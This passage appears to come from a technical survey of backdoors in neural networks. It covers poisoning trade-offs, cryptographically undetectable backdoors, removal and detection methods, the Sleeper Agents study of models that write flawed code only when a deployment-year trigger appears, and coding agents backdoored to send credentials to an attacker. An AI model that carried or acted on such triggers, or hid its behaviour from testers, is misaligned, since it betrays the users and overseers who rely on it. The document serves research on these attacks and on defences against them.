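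Raising the poisoned share from 0.5% to 5% increases 1/(1 − ρ) only from 1.005 to 1.053, while 1/ρ falls from 200 to 20. The extra poison therefore greatly tightens the bound for the backdoor and barely loosens the one for clean inputs. Because these are only upper bounds, and R can change with the amount of poison, a small loss of clean accuracy is plausible but not proven.

Wang, Kundu and colleagues also ran a simulation 20 times with 100 training points, a fifth of them poisoned. Larger triggers reduced the error on both clean and triggered points. Clean error was highest when the trigger pushed poisoned points into the other class's region, where their false labels contradicted genuine ones.

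### When a measured loss is real

Suppose that ten clean models average 94.7% and ten backdoored ones average 94.5%. With the standard deviation of 0.15 points that Jordan found between runs, the standard error of this 0.2-point gap is 0.067 points. With 20 runs in total, a 95% confidence interval extends 2.10 standard errors to either side, from 0.06 to 0.34 points. The interval excludes zero, so the loss is probably real, though too small for a buyer to notice. With only three runs of each kind, the same gap would give an interval from −0.14 to 0.54 points, which is compatible with no loss.

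A backdoor may have lowered clean accuracy even if the confidence interval for the loss includes zero. To rule out a loss of more than 0.1 percentage points when the true loss is zero, a researcher would need about 20 training runs with the backdoor and 20 without it.

### Whether a stronger backdoor costs more

An attacker can strengthen the trigger in the training images while poisoning the same number of them. Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026), in *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, did this with an 18-layer network and two classes of CIFAR-10. They poisoned 5% of the training set with a small corner patch, varied the patch's strength in the training images, and kept it fixed at test time. Averaged over 25 runs, clean accuracy rose as the training trigger became stronger. The attack success rate rose at first and then fell.

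Their explanation is that a poisoned image with a faint trigger looks like an ordinary image with the wrong label, so it distorts what the model learns about ordinary images. A conspicuous trigger lets the model associate the false label with the trigger alone. If the trigger is too conspicuous in training, the model can match the false labels with only a slight sensitivity to it, and the weaker patch used at test time has too little effect.

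For a linear classifier trained with squared error, Flynn and colleagues derive approximate formulas for both effects. If α is the strength of the training trigger, then

sensitivity to the trigger ≈ Aα / (B + Cα²), and

sensitivity to the real difference between the classes ≈ (D + Eα²) / (B + Cα²).

A to E are positive constants that depend on the data, the training and the amount of poison. Sensitivity to the trigger peaks at α = √(B/C) and then declines, while sensitivity to the real difference keeps rising. Raising α therefore improves both the backdoor's reliability and clean accuracy up to the peak, after which clean accuracy still improves but the backdoor gets weaker.

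In experiments with BadNets on CIFAR-10, Wang, Kundu and colleagues also found that a stronger backdoor did not lower clean accuracy. When they doubled the trigger's pixel value from 15 to 30 (out of 255), clean accuracy rose from 90% to 93% and attack success from 87% to 99%. They report no margin of error, but a 3-point gap is far larger than normal variation between runs.

Comparisons between attacks also show no simple link between strength and cost. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Stealth-Potency Trade-off in Clean-Image Backdoors with Generative Trigger Optimization*, tested several older attacks on one type of network. Their clean CIFAR-10 models had an average accuracy of 93.9%:

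| Attack | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Loss against clean models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint noise specific to each image | 99.7% | 93.4% | 0.5 points |
| Blended picture | 94.1% | 93.7% | 0.2 points |
| Wave pattern | 80.4% | 93.7% | 0.2 points |
| Input-aware trigger | 79.6% | 90.5% | 3.4 points |
| BadNets | 73.8% | 93.2% | 0.7 points |
| Warping | 72.0% | 91.1% | 2.8 points |

The two most reliable backdoors lowered clean accuracy by half a point or less, and the two that lowered it most were among the less reliable. Losses of 0.2 points could be chance, but losses of 2.8 and 3.4 points almost certainly are not. Warping and input-aware attacks may lower accuracy more because their triggers are harder to separate from ordinary variation, or because they also change how the model trains.

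Some ways of strengthening a backdoor lower clean accuracy, as when Gu and colleagues amplified the weights leading to the sticker neurons without retraining the model to compensate. *Kerkoporta* (2026), a study of coding agents, assumes that implanting a backdoor in a language model by fine-tuning lowers its ordinary performance somewhat, and examines how much of that loss later training recovers.

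### Clean-image backdoors

An attacker who labels images for a developer may be able to change the labels but not the images. In a clean-image backdoor, the attacker picks ordinary images that share some trait, such as a yellowish background, and gives them all the same false label. To use the backdoor, the attacker adds that trait to another image.

This ties the backdoor's success to a loss of accuracy, because ordinary test images have the trait too. Let p be the share of images outside the attacker's class that have it, and let δ be the share of those that the model does not assign to the attacker's class. The model then misclassifies at least p(1 − δ) of all ordinary images outside that class. Xu, Yang and colleagues prove that

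attack success rate ≥ 1 − δ − ε,

where ε is the total variation distance between the images the attacker produces and the ordinary images with the trait. A strong guarantee requires a small δ, and with a small δ the model loses about p. If p is 1% and there are ten equally common classes, it will misclassify about 0.9% of all images for this reason. The attacker can reduce the loss only by choosing a rarer trait or by accepting a weaker guarantee.

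Averaged over six image datasets, older clean-image attacks often had to lower clean accuracy by more than 8 points to exceed a 50% success rate. The loss can also be concentrated in one class. When FLIP, an attack from 2024, targeted a single class of CIFAR-10, clean accuracy fell by only 1.7 points overall but by 13.3 points in the class whose images the attacker mislabelled. That class accounts for about 1.3 of the 1.7 points.

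Xu, Yang and colleagues say their attack, GCB, avoids this trade-off. It uses an image generator to find a trait that is easy for a network to learn but has little to do with the image's class, so a few false labels are enough to implant the backdoor. With 0.1% of the eligible CIFAR-10 images mislabelled, the attack success rate was 98.5%. They report that clean accuracy fell by 0.2 points on average, and by at most 0.5 points in any class.

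GCB greatly improves the trade-off but does not remove it. On CIFAR-100, reducing the share of false labels from 1% to 0.1% lowered the success rate from 96.7% to 45.9%. On CIFAR-10, clean accuracy with 1% false labels was 92.6%. This is 1.3 points below the clean models, close to the 0.9-point loss that the calculation above predicts. A 95% interval for the loss is 1.0 to 1.6 points, assuming that the clean figure averages five runs, that the backdoored figure comes from one, and that runs vary as much as Jordan's did. The two figures come from separate experiments, so the backdoor may not account for the whole gap.

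The trade-off also appears with photographs that can contain several kinds of object. On one such collection, an older attack called CIB succeeded 87.5% of the time, compared with 67.5% for GCB. But the model recognised the mislabelled class less well under CIB, with an average precision of 74.8%, compared with 93.5% under GCB.

GCB also shows that the clean accuracy lost by implanting a backdoor is a poor guide to the accuracy lost by defending against it. With 2,500 clean images, FT-SAM reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 1.8% and left clean accuracy unchanged. A defence that alters images lowered clean accuracy by almost 15 points, yet the backdoor still worked 93.2% of the time.

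### Networks with little to spare

A supply-chain attacker can overwrite part of a finished network. Qi, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Practical Deployment-Stage Backdoor Attack on Deep Neural Networks*, replaced a narrow strip running through the network, often a single channel wide, with a tiny network that reacts only to the trigger. Everything the strip had contributed to the ordinary task disappeared. They made ten attempts for each type of network, and the table shows the median losses:

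| Network | Images | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | CIFAR-10 | 0.2 points |
| Wide-ResNet-40 | CIFAR-10 | 0.6 points |
| ResNet-110 | CIFAR-10 | 3.5 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | CIFAR-10 | 9.4 points |
| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 1.3 points |
| ResNet-101 | ImageNet | 5.7 points |
| MobileNet-V2 | ImageNet | 13.6 points |

The median attack success rate was above 99% in every row, so the strength of the backdoor cannot explain the differences in clean accuracy. The width of the networks probably explains them. VGG-16 has wide layers, and the strip took up less than 0.05% of the network. MobileNet-V2 is a compact network designed with few spare channels, so each one matters more. Qi and colleagues chose the strips arbitrarily and found that some mattered much more than others, so an attacker who could measure their importance might lose less clean accuracy.

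DFBA's low clean accuracy shows that editing weights can also make a model less accurate on clean inputs. In theory, though, an attacker can avoid almost all of this loss. Goldwasser and colleagues describe a backdoor built from digital signatures. Nobody with limited computing power can find even one input that the original and backdoored models treat differently, so the two models' error rates must be comparable.

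### Triggers that resemble natural variation

Backdoors also lower clean accuracy when ordinary inputs partly resemble triggered ones, even if the attacker controls the training. When Lee and colleagues used naturally occurring patterns as triggers, their larger teacher lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy, which is too much to be ordinary variation between runs.

In this attack, persistence and clean accuracy do conflict. The teacher often misclassifies the same clean images that carry the backdoor into the student. Choosing a very rare trait, as GCB does, would reduce the loss of clean accuracy, but it would also leave fewer distillation images from which the student could learn the backdoor.

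The attacker may gain stealth in return. *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) shows that, without assumptions about the structure of the training data, no method can distinguish a backdoor from a naturally occurring feature.

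## Proofs that a backdoor can be hidden, and what they say about removal

Unlike an experiment, a proof can cover attacks and defences that nobody has invented yet. Cryptographers have proved that some backdoors are undetectable by any efficient method, and that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor she cannot detect. Most of these proofs concern much simpler models than the networks in the previous sections, so how far they apply in practice is a separate question.

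### A backdoor locked with a digital signature

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* begins with the example of a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. A dishonest company could secretly sell applicants a service that changes a few minor digits in their applications so that the model approves the loan.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues build such a backdoor from a digital signature, which software companies use to show that an update is genuine. The signer produces signatures with a secret key, and anyone can check them with a matching public key. Forging a signature without the secret key would take an infeasible amount of computing, even for someone who has seen many valid ones. The backdoored model treats one part of each input as a message and another part as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the model gives the answer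 the attacker wrote in the message. Otherwise it gives the original model's answer.

A simpler version of the backdoor would also rarely activate by accident. The attacker divides the numbers in an input into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group, which sets whether the count of positive numbers in that group must be odd or even. The backdoor activates only if every group matches its bit. For any given input, the chance that randomly chosen bits all match is 2^−n, or about one in a billion for n = 30. The attacker can make any input match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. But anyone who reads the weights can work out the secret bits, whereas a model that checks signatures contains only the public key.

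The signature backdoor hardly affects clean accuracy, and a defender who can only submit inputs and observe the answers cannot detect it. The proof assumes the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues also prove that the backdoor is non-replicable, meaning that someone who intercepts triggered inputs cannot use them to make new ones. A defender who reads the weights may still notice the part of the network that checks signatures. This part can fit into a four-layer network that looks fairly natural, but the researchers have no proof that it would escape notice.

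### Persistence under gradient descent

Fine-tuning usually works by gradient descent. The gradient for a weight measures how much a tiny change in that weight would alter the model's error. Training changes each weight in proportion to its gradient, so a weight with a gradient of zero does not change.

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that an attacker can rewrite any network so that every gradient is zero, whatever data and error measure the defender uses. The new network takes a majority vote among three identical copies of the old one, so changing a single weight in one copy can't change the result. Small changes to the vote itself have no effect either. The vote adds up three answers of 0 or 1 and checks whether the total reaches 1.5. Because the copies agree, the total is always 0 or 3, and any cut-off between those would give the same result. The new network is about three times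 as large as the old one and one layer deeper, and it gives the same answer on every input.

Fine-tuning cannot remove this backdoor because it moves none of the model's weights, but a defender who tried it would find that nothing had changed, and she could not adapt the model to a new task. The theorem also does not cover repairs such as pruning, which could delete the signature checker. Most natural versions of the signature backdoor survive gradient descent even without the three copies, because clean inputs never carry a valid signature. The checker therefore stays off and the gradients inside it vanish, much as with the dormant backdoor neurons that Liu and colleagues described.

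Distillation into a new network would remove the signature backdoor, provided the defender chooses the images herself. The backdoored teacher and the clean model give the same answers on every input she can find, so the student learns what it would have learned from the clean model. The property that hides this backdoor from queries therefore also guarantees that distillation removes it. The defender loses no more accuracy and uses no more computing than she would in distilling a clean model.

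### Hidden directions in random networks

For two simple kinds of network, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues give a stronger guarantee that holds even against a defender who can read every weight. Both kinds have a single hidden layer whose weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the output. The attacker follows the prescribed training procedure on the prescribed data and tampers only with the random number generator.

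In one of these networks, neuron i has a list of random weights g_i, and its output for an input x is max(0, g_i · x). The network outputs "yes" if the average output of its neurons exceeds a threshold. In a clean network, the weights have a variance of 1 in every direction. The attacker raises the variance to 1 + θ along one secret direction ν, which has only a few nonzero entries. To activate the backdoor, the attacker adds λν to an input.

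If g_i · x has a standard deviation of σ, the average output is σ/√(2π), or about 0.4σ. Suppose that θ = 1 and λ = 2, and that ordinary inputs have length 1 and lie at right angles to ν:

| Input | Average output in a clean network | Average output in the backdoored network |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| With 2ν added | 0.89 | 1.20 |

With a threshold of 1, only the backdoored network outputs "yes" for the altered input. The alteration also raises the clean network's average, though by less, because any addition that lengthens the input does so.

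The extra variance is hard to find because random weights always vary more in some directions than in others. In a network with as many neurons as input numbers, the measured variances range from about 0 to 4 by chance alone, so a variance of 2 along ν does not stand out. The defender could look for extra variance in small sets of input numbers instead, but there are about 2 × 10^57 ways to choose 30 numbers out of 1,000.

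The proof shows that, for suitable settings, an efficient detector could also solve the planted clique problem. In this problem, each pair of people in a large group know each other with a probability of one half, but someone may have secretly introduced all the members of a small subgroup to one another. Nobody knows an efficient way to tell whether this has happened if the subgroup is much smaller than the square root of the whole group's size. Researchers widely believe that none exists, but have not proved it. Eggen, Reiestad and colleagues (2026) add in *Backdoor Channels Hidden in Latent Space* that the detector's advantage shrinks towards zero more slowly than cryptographers normally require.

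The neurons of the other network compute cos(2π(g · x + b)), where g and b are normally random. The attacker instead chooses each g so that its product with a secret vector s lies almost exactly halfway between two whole numbers. Adding s to an input then shifts every cosine by half a turn, plus whole turns that make no difference, so every neuron's output changes sign, and so does the model's answer. Detecting the tampering would require solving lattice problems, which are the basis for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. The bank could demand proof that the company had run the right training procedure on the right data, but this would not help unless the company also proved that its random numbers were genuine.

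The two constructions have different strengths:

| Property | Signature backdoor | Backdoor in a random network |
|---|---|---|
| Works in any classifier | Yes | No |
| Undetectable through queries | Proved | Proved |
| Undetectable with full access to the weights | No | Proved |
| Persistent under gradient descent | Proved | Open |
| Non-replicable | Proved | No |

The backdoors in random networks are easy to copy because the attacker adds the same secret pattern to every input. Anyone who sees one input before and after the change can recover the pattern by subtracting the original from the changed version.

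The signature backdoor combines unchanged clean accuracy, stealth against queries and persistence under gradient descent, so an attacker does not always have to trade one of these for another. It is still unknown whether a backdoor can combine all three against a defender who reads the weights. An attacker could apply the three-copy construction to a backdoored random network, and the result would be indistinguishable from a clean random network rewritten in the same way. But ordinary training does not produce networks made of three identical copies, so a defender would have good reason to be suspicious.

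### Why poisoning cannot provide such guarantees

Both constructions require a supply-chain attacker. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) proves that an attacker who works only through the labels of poisoned data cannot hide the trigger rule in this way. If training on m labelled examples produces a model that distinguishes triggered from ordinary inputs with error at most ε, a defender with m such examples can run the same training and obtain a model that recognises triggers equally well. Training cannot plant a rule that is too hard for any efficient learner to learn.

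Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined which lists were triggers. One rule depended on the number in a single secret position. After training with 10,000 triggers, the attacker's models separated new triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's with 85% to 93%. Another rule combined all 16 numbers using secret weights. With this rule, the attacker's and the defender's models both stayed at about 50% accuracy on new lists, which is chance, although the attacker's models classified 82% to 87% of their training examples correctly.

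The theorem is only about reconstructing the trigger rule. It does not show that a defender can detect or remove a poisoned backdoor, and it assumes she has labelled examples of triggered inputs, which she usually lacks. In another of Kaneko's experiments, the trigger was a set of strings that all had to be present, and the defender used trigger inversion to find examples. For three to eight strings, she typically needed about three times as many examples as with perfect labels. With ten strings, most attempts failed. The theorem also does not cover attackers who design the poisoned inputs themselves around a secret key.

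### Removing a backdoor without detecting it

A defender may be able to remove even an undetectable backdoor, because repair does not require detection. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024) compare this to washing one's hands, which removes unseen germs and does no harm if there are none.

Their method comes from an older technique for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo n but gives wrong answers on a random 15% of inputs. To compute x + y, the user picks a random number u and has the program compute x + u and y − u, then add the two results. The chance that any of the three steps goes wrong is at most 45%. Repeating this with new random numbers and taking the most common answer makes an error very unlikely, although the user never finds out which inputs the program gets wrong.

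A backdoored model is similar, except that the attacker chooses where it goes wrong. The defender therefore works out the answer for a suspicious input from the model's answers to other inputs, without querying the model on the suspicious one. Suppose the true answer is always twice the input, but the attacker has made the model answer 99 for an input of 10. The defender submits 4 and 7 and receives 8 and 14. A straight line through these points gives the correct answer of 20 for an input of 10.

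Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues extend this to inputs with n numbers, where the true labels are close to a linear function. The defender picks two points on a line through the suspicious input so that each point alone is as random as an ordinary input. The attacker cannot corrupt many ordinary inputs without lowering the model's accuracy, so the model's answers at both points are probably right. The defender uses them to estimate the label of the suspicious input, repeats this with other lines and takes the median estimate. She needs no labelled data, and the number of queries does not grow with n, whereas training a linear model from scratch would take a number of examples at least proportional to n.

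The method magnifies the model's ordinary errors because the two points tend to lie far from the suspicious input. To keep the final error within δ, the defender needs a model that is accurate to within δ/(20n) on most inputs. If n is 1,000 and the defender can accept an error of 1 unit, the model must usually be accurate to within 0.00005 units. A refined version, which uses some labelled data and assumes harmless noise in the true labels, reduces the magnification from about n to about n^0.9. For polynomials of degree d, the magnification can be as large as (nd²)^d, up to a constant factor in the base, which quickly becomes impractical.

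Another of their methods produces a whole clean model. It applies to labels that depend mainly on a few parities, where a parity is whether an even or odd number of certain input bits are set. If the suspect model is accurate enough, these parities can be detected from its answers, whatever the attacker has done elsewhere. The defender finds them by querying the model, then discards it and estimates the weight of each parity from her own labelled data. For decision trees whose depth is the logarithm of n, this takes much less computing than the best known way of learning from examples alone, but the suspect model's error rate has to be of the order of 1/n² or lower.

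Under these conditions, the methods remove even a cryptographically undetectable backdoor, regardless of how the attacker built the model. The defender can check the model's average accuracy with a modest number of labelled examples, but she has to assume that the true labels have the required mathematical form. The main results also require inputs spread uniformly over a known region. Nobody has shown that photographs of road signs meet such conditions, and Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues describe their results as preliminary evidence that the approach could work for real models.

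*Planting Undetectable Backdoors* proposed an earlier defence that assumes less about the labels. The defender averages the model's answers to many copies of an input, each with different random noise added, which prevents small changes in the input from having large effects. This blocks a backdoor if the trigger is much smaller than the noise. More noise blocks larger triggers but lowers clean accuracy, and an attacker who knows the noise level can choose a larger trigger. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues point out that an attacker can also corrupt the model's answers to every input near a chosen one, so averaging those answers does not help. Their own method avoids this problem because it queries the model across the whole range of ordinary inputs.

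### What a defender has to assume

Defenders who inspect training data must also make assumptions. In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues pasted hats onto some of the cat photographs in ImageNet and left every label correct. Models trained on these photographs tended to classify other images containing a hat as cats. A defender cannot tell from the data alone that the hats are a backdoor, because cats might simply wear hats more often in this collection. Natural trojans raise the same problem. Adding a tennis ball to an unrelated photograph can make an ImageNet model classify it as "tennis ball".

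Khaddaj and colleagues therefore assume that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the training data. Let g(k) be the model's average output on images with a certain feature when exactly k training images contain it. The strength of the feature is

s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k),

which is how much one more example changes the output. To illustrate this, they put a red square on 1% of the CIFAR-10 training images and trained 100,000 models on random halves of the data. If some natural feature were stronger than the planted one, they argue, it would make a better backdoor, and a defender would have no reason to single out the weaker one. Under their assumption, they prove that an algorithm can identify the poisoned images, and an approximate version worked against a range of standard attacks.

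This gives some theoretical support to the trade-off that Lukas and Kerschbaum found for poisoning attackers, because a more effective trigger is more likely to be the strongest feature. But the measure of strength is the effect of one additional image, so a trigger that the model learns slowly from many images could end up reliable without being especially strong. The algorithm also requires access to the training data.

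Christiano, Hilton, Lecomte and Xu (2024) study a defender who has the finished model and must decide whether a particular input is a trigger. In their game, the attacker picks a function from a known class, together with a backdoored version that differs from it on only a few inputs. The defender can read the backdoored version and see its outputs on random inputs, but she has no correctly labelled data. They prove that she can win efficiently if an efficient algorithm can learn every function in the class. She can train a new model on the suspect model's outputs on random inputs, which are nearly all correct, and flag any input on which the two models' outputs differ. This is close to distillation, and it may take as much computation as training a model from scratch.

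They also prove that no efficient defence exists for the class of all reasonably small circuits, assuming that obfuscation is possible. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that it does the same thing but nobody can work out how. Kaneko notes that this result does not apply to attackers who poison the training data, because they cannot choose the function directly.

The results differ from those on removal partly because the games give the attacker different powers. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues let the attacker choose the input but not the true labels, while Christiano and colleagues let the attacker choose the labelling function but draw the input at random. The first game is closer to an attack on road signs, where the attacker chooses which sign to put a sticker on but has no control over what real signs mean.

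*Game of Trojans* (Sahabandu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) analyses an attacker and a detector that keep adapting to each other. The detector is a classifier that receives a model's outputs on random inputs and estimates whether the model is clean. The attacker trains a copy of the detector, retrains the backdoored model to fool it, updates the detector, and repeats. The attacker minimises the sum of three losses, which measure how easily the detector recognises the model, how often the trigger fails, and how many errors the model makes on clean inputs. At the optimum, the outputs of clean and backdoored models have the same distribution, so the detector can do no better than guess.

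The argument assumes the model has enough spare capacity to meet all three aims at once, and real training may not reach the optimum. In experiments on three image datasets and one dataset of spoken commands, however, the adapted models evaded Neural Cleanse, STRIP and two other detectors, and remained accurate on both clean and triggered inputs. The proof covers only detectors that examine outputs, and a model with normal outputs can still have suspicious weights. The game also does not include repair.

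### Hidden directions in deep networks

Eggen and colleagues tried to apply the hidden-direction backdoor to modern image classifiers. They used ResNet18, an 18-layer network, and the Vision Transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. Any trained classifier has internal directions that separate one class from another. The attacker strengthens one of these directions by adding a "spike" of extra variance to the weights near the output, then computes a faint trigger that pushes images of one class along that direction into another class.

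The original proof does not apply to this attack because it requires independent random weights and a random secret direction. Training makes weights depend on one another, and a defender can estimate a direction that separates two known classes. Eggen and colleagues conjecture that detection is still infeasible in practice, because trained networks naturally contain many strong directions that look like planted ones. They restrict the conjecture to defenders who cannot train clean models for comparison, and do not know how small the spike has to be.

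They tested 16 combinations of network, image set and pair of classes, with ten runs of each. These five show the range of results:

| Network and task | Trigger success in the clean model | Trigger success in the backdoored model | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet18, blood cells | 19% | 96% | 98% | 98% |
| ResNet18, CIFAR-10, deer to horse | 64% | 90% | 94% | 89% |
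| ResNet18, tissue, background to debris | 53% | 85% | 93% | 84% |
| Vision Transformer, blood cells | 0% | 89% | 99% | 99% |
| Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10, car to truck | 91% | 95% | 95% | 94% |

Clean accuracy falls by up to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and up to 9 points on tissue images, a loss that Eggen and colleagues call negligible. The triggers also often fool the clean model. In the last row, the trigger is essentially an adversarial example, and the backdoor adds only 4 points to its success rate. In both blood-cell rows, the backdoor accounts for most of the trigger's success and has no visible effect on clean accuracy.

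The main defences Eggen and colleagues tested were fine-pruning, clipping extreme weights, adding noise to the weights, Neural Cleanse, and SmoothInv, which tries to reconstruct a trigger from a single image. They also tried pruning and fine-tuning separately. Neural Cleanse detected none of the backdoors, as expected for triggers designed for a single class. When defenders could lose up to 5% of clean accuracy, at least 44% of triggers still worked after pruning, 35% after clipping and 55% after adding noise. The researchers conclude that no defence neutralised the backdoor without making the model unusable.

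That conclusion is too strong, because the trigger's success rate should be compared with its rate in a clean model. In one of the blood-cell tasks, the trigger worked 90% of the time in the backdoored ResNet18 and 49% of the time in the clean one. Clipping lowered the backdoored model's rate to 54%, removing about 36 of the 41 percentage points that the backdoor had added, and reduced clean accuracy from 97% to 96%.

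Eggen and colleagues did not test adversarial neuron pruning, Lipschitz-based pruning, FT-SAM or distillation into a new network. A defender might also be able to repair the network more simply, by discarding the final layer, which is the only one the attack changes, and training a new one on trusted images. This would remove the spike and leave only the weaknesses that the clean network already had. Companies often replace the final layer when they adapt a network to new classes.

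The strength of the spike, θ, affects both trigger success and clean accuracy. For one blood-cell task with ResNet18, the results were:

| Spike strength | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 23.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.025 | 88.1% | 98.2% |
| 0.1 | 96.9% | 98.2% |
| 0.25 | 98.6% | 97.4% |
| 0.5 | 99.9% | 92.3% |
| 1 | 100.0% | 80.7% |

Increasing the spike's strength to 0.1 makes the backdoor much more reliable without any measurable loss of accuracy. Increasing it further adds the last 3 points of attack success but lowers accuracy by 17.5 points. A stronger spike should also be easier to detect, but Eggen and colleagues did not measure how strength affects detectability or persistence.

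Choudhary and colleagues, also in 2026, do offer a proof for pre-trained image classifiers. Their attacker hides the backdoor under random noise added to the weights, and the proof compares the result with a clean model with similar noise added. Eggen and colleagues object that ordinary training doesn't produce such a noisy model. Choudhary and colleagues consider the comparison fair because the noisy clean model is harmless. Eggen and colleagues also object that the proof depends on ReLU, the max(0, ·) function in the random network above, while many newer networks use smoother functions.

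Choudhary and colleagues prove that a defender cannot separate harmful noisy models from harmless ones. This matters if noisy weights are common, for instance because suppliers add noise for legitimate reasons. If a company rejects all noisy weights, the relevant guarantee would be that a defender cannot separate harmful models from ordinarily trained ones. Eggen and colleagues have only a conjecture for that case. They expect a proof to require a mathematical description of how the weights of trained networks vary, which does not yet exist.

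## Backdoors that survive further training of language models

Companies often fine-tune a downloaded language model on examples of their own task before using it, and some add reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that earned a reward. Developers use the same methods for safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Any of this training can weaken or remove a backdoor. In image models, a poisoning attacker who makes a backdoor persistent often makes it easier to detect, while a supply-chain attacker can sometimes avoid this trade-off. Researchers studying language models have concentrated on persistence, and few experiments measure persistence and detectability on the same model.

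### Sleeper Agents

In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger, Denison and colleagues at Anthropic planted backdoors in language models to test whether safety training would remove them. Some models wrote secure code when the prompt contained one year, but code with hidden security flaws when it contained the following year. The researchers used the two years to represent training and deployment because they wanted to imitate a model that behaves well only while its developers are testing it. Other models gave a hostile reply to every question when a trigger was present.

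The backdoors could survive supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and adversarial training, in which developers look for prompts that provoke bad behaviour and train the model to respond well to them. The explainer *AI sleeper agents* recounts that the backdoors persisted most in the largest models.

They were not hard to detect, however. Anthropic's *Probes catch sleeper agents* describes a test that needs neither the trigger nor an example of the bad behaviour:

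1. The defender gives the model two short texts. Both ask whether it is a helpful AI, and one contains the answer "yes" and the other "no".
2. She records the model's internal features at the end of each text, at a middle layer, and subtracts one set from the other. The result is a direction in the space of features.
3. For each new prompt, she measures how far the features at its end lie along this direction, and flags the prompt if the score is high.

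In a model that writes flawed code, this probe separated prompts that activate the backdoor from other prompts with an area under the ROC curve of 0.993. In a Claude 2 model without a backdoor, the same method did not separate the two groups of prompts. Random directions did poorly on average, though the best of 1,000 reached 0.953.

The probe works because the backdoor causes a large change in the model's features. In the middle layers, the features of coding questions vary most along a direction that tracks whether the trigger is present. The spectral test for poisoned images relies on the same kind of change. Non-coding questions never activate this backdoor, and their features are much the same in both years, so the probe seems to respond to the coming misbehaviour and not merely to the date.

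Because the probe flags individual prompts, a company can use it to detect when someone enters the trigger, but not to find a backdoor that nobody has activated. Anthropic also cautions that the way the researchers planted the backdoors may have made the signal unusually strong.

Nor did persistence under safety training mean persistence under every repair. Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Jailbreak Backdoor Attack*, tested a public Sleeper Agents model with 7 billion parameters:

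| Repair | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 93.2% |
| Further safety training | 92.0% |
| CROW, which trains the layers to respond more consistently | 59.5% |
| BEEAR, which trains the model to stay safe when its features shift as a trigger would shift them | 0.0% |
| Wanda, which deletes the least important weights | 0.0% |

These figures don't include the accuracy lost in each repair. On another model, the lightest pruning that Zhang and colleagues measured lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 5.8 points, so a company might not accept the repair in the last row. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) mentions another specialised repair, targeted latent adversarial training, which improved backdoor removal without knowledge of the trigger.

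### Coding agents

In *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026) studied coding agents with 3, 7 and 30 billion parameters. Agents are language models that act through tools, for example by editing files and running commands. In the study, a supply-chain attacker plants a backdoor that makes the agent send secret credentials to the attacker when it reads a certain comment in code. A developer then fine-tunes the model on 5,000 records of successful coding work and applies reinforcement learning that rewards fixing software faults. The attacker cannot see the developer's data.

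The researchers also built a refined version of each backdoor, which the attacker trains further before release so that it will last longer. They tested every model on 100 triggered inputs:

| Model | Backdoor | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | Original | 8% | 7% |
| 3 billion | Refined | 21% | 22% |
| 7 billion | Original | 20% | 20% |
| 7 billion | Refined | 74% | 76% |
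| 30 billion | Original | 7% | 8% |
| 30 billion | Refined | 37% | 36% |

The original backdoors all had a 100% success rate before the developer's training. Fine-tuning removed most of that success, and reinforcement learning barely changed what remained. One likely reason is that the developer's tasks never contain the trigger, so the reward never penalises the backdoor behaviour. Reinforcement learning also used a learning rate at most a hundredth of that used in fine-tuning and ran for 150 steps instead of 3,000, so it probably changed the weights much less. A longer run or a higher learning rate might have a different effect.

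Attack success sometimes rose during reinforcement learning. When the trigger appeared early in the agent's work, success rose from 6% to 12% for the original backdoor in the 30-billion-parameter model, and from 34% to 42% for the refined backdoor in the 7-billion-parameter model. With 100 test inputs, both changes could be due to chance. Chance is a less likely explanation for an increase from 51% to 70% in an earlier version of the experiment. Hubinger and colleagues had also seen a slight rise in one case, and suggested that either noise or the model's improved ability caused it.

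That earlier version used almost the same procedure but divided the data differently, and more of the original backdoors survived fine-tuning. The survival rate was 49% instead of 8% in the 3-billion-parameter model, and 40% instead of 20% in the 7-billion-parameter model. The data sets overlapped slightly, but the attacker's planting data and the developer's data shared only two records. A single survival rate is therefore a rough guide to what another developer would see.

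The choice of training data also seems to matter for removal. When Zhan and colleagues fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter model for another 3,100 steps on the same records, the success rate fell only from 20% to 17%. The same number of further steps on new records reduced it to 2%. The new records came from failed attempts at coding tasks, so their novelty may not be the only reason for the larger drop. The researchers did not measure how well the model still worked in this experiment.

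### Why some backdoors survive fine-tuning

Zhan and colleagues explain survival by looking at a single step of the developer's training. Let L(θ) be the backdoor loss of a model with weights θ, which is low when the model is very likely to produce the attacker's command on triggered inputs. Let g_b be the gradient of this loss, g_c the gradient of the developer's own loss on clean data, and η the learning rate. The developer's step changes the weights to θ − ηg_c. To a first approximation, the new backdoor loss is

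L(θ − ηg_c) ≈ L(θ) − η · (g_b · g_c).

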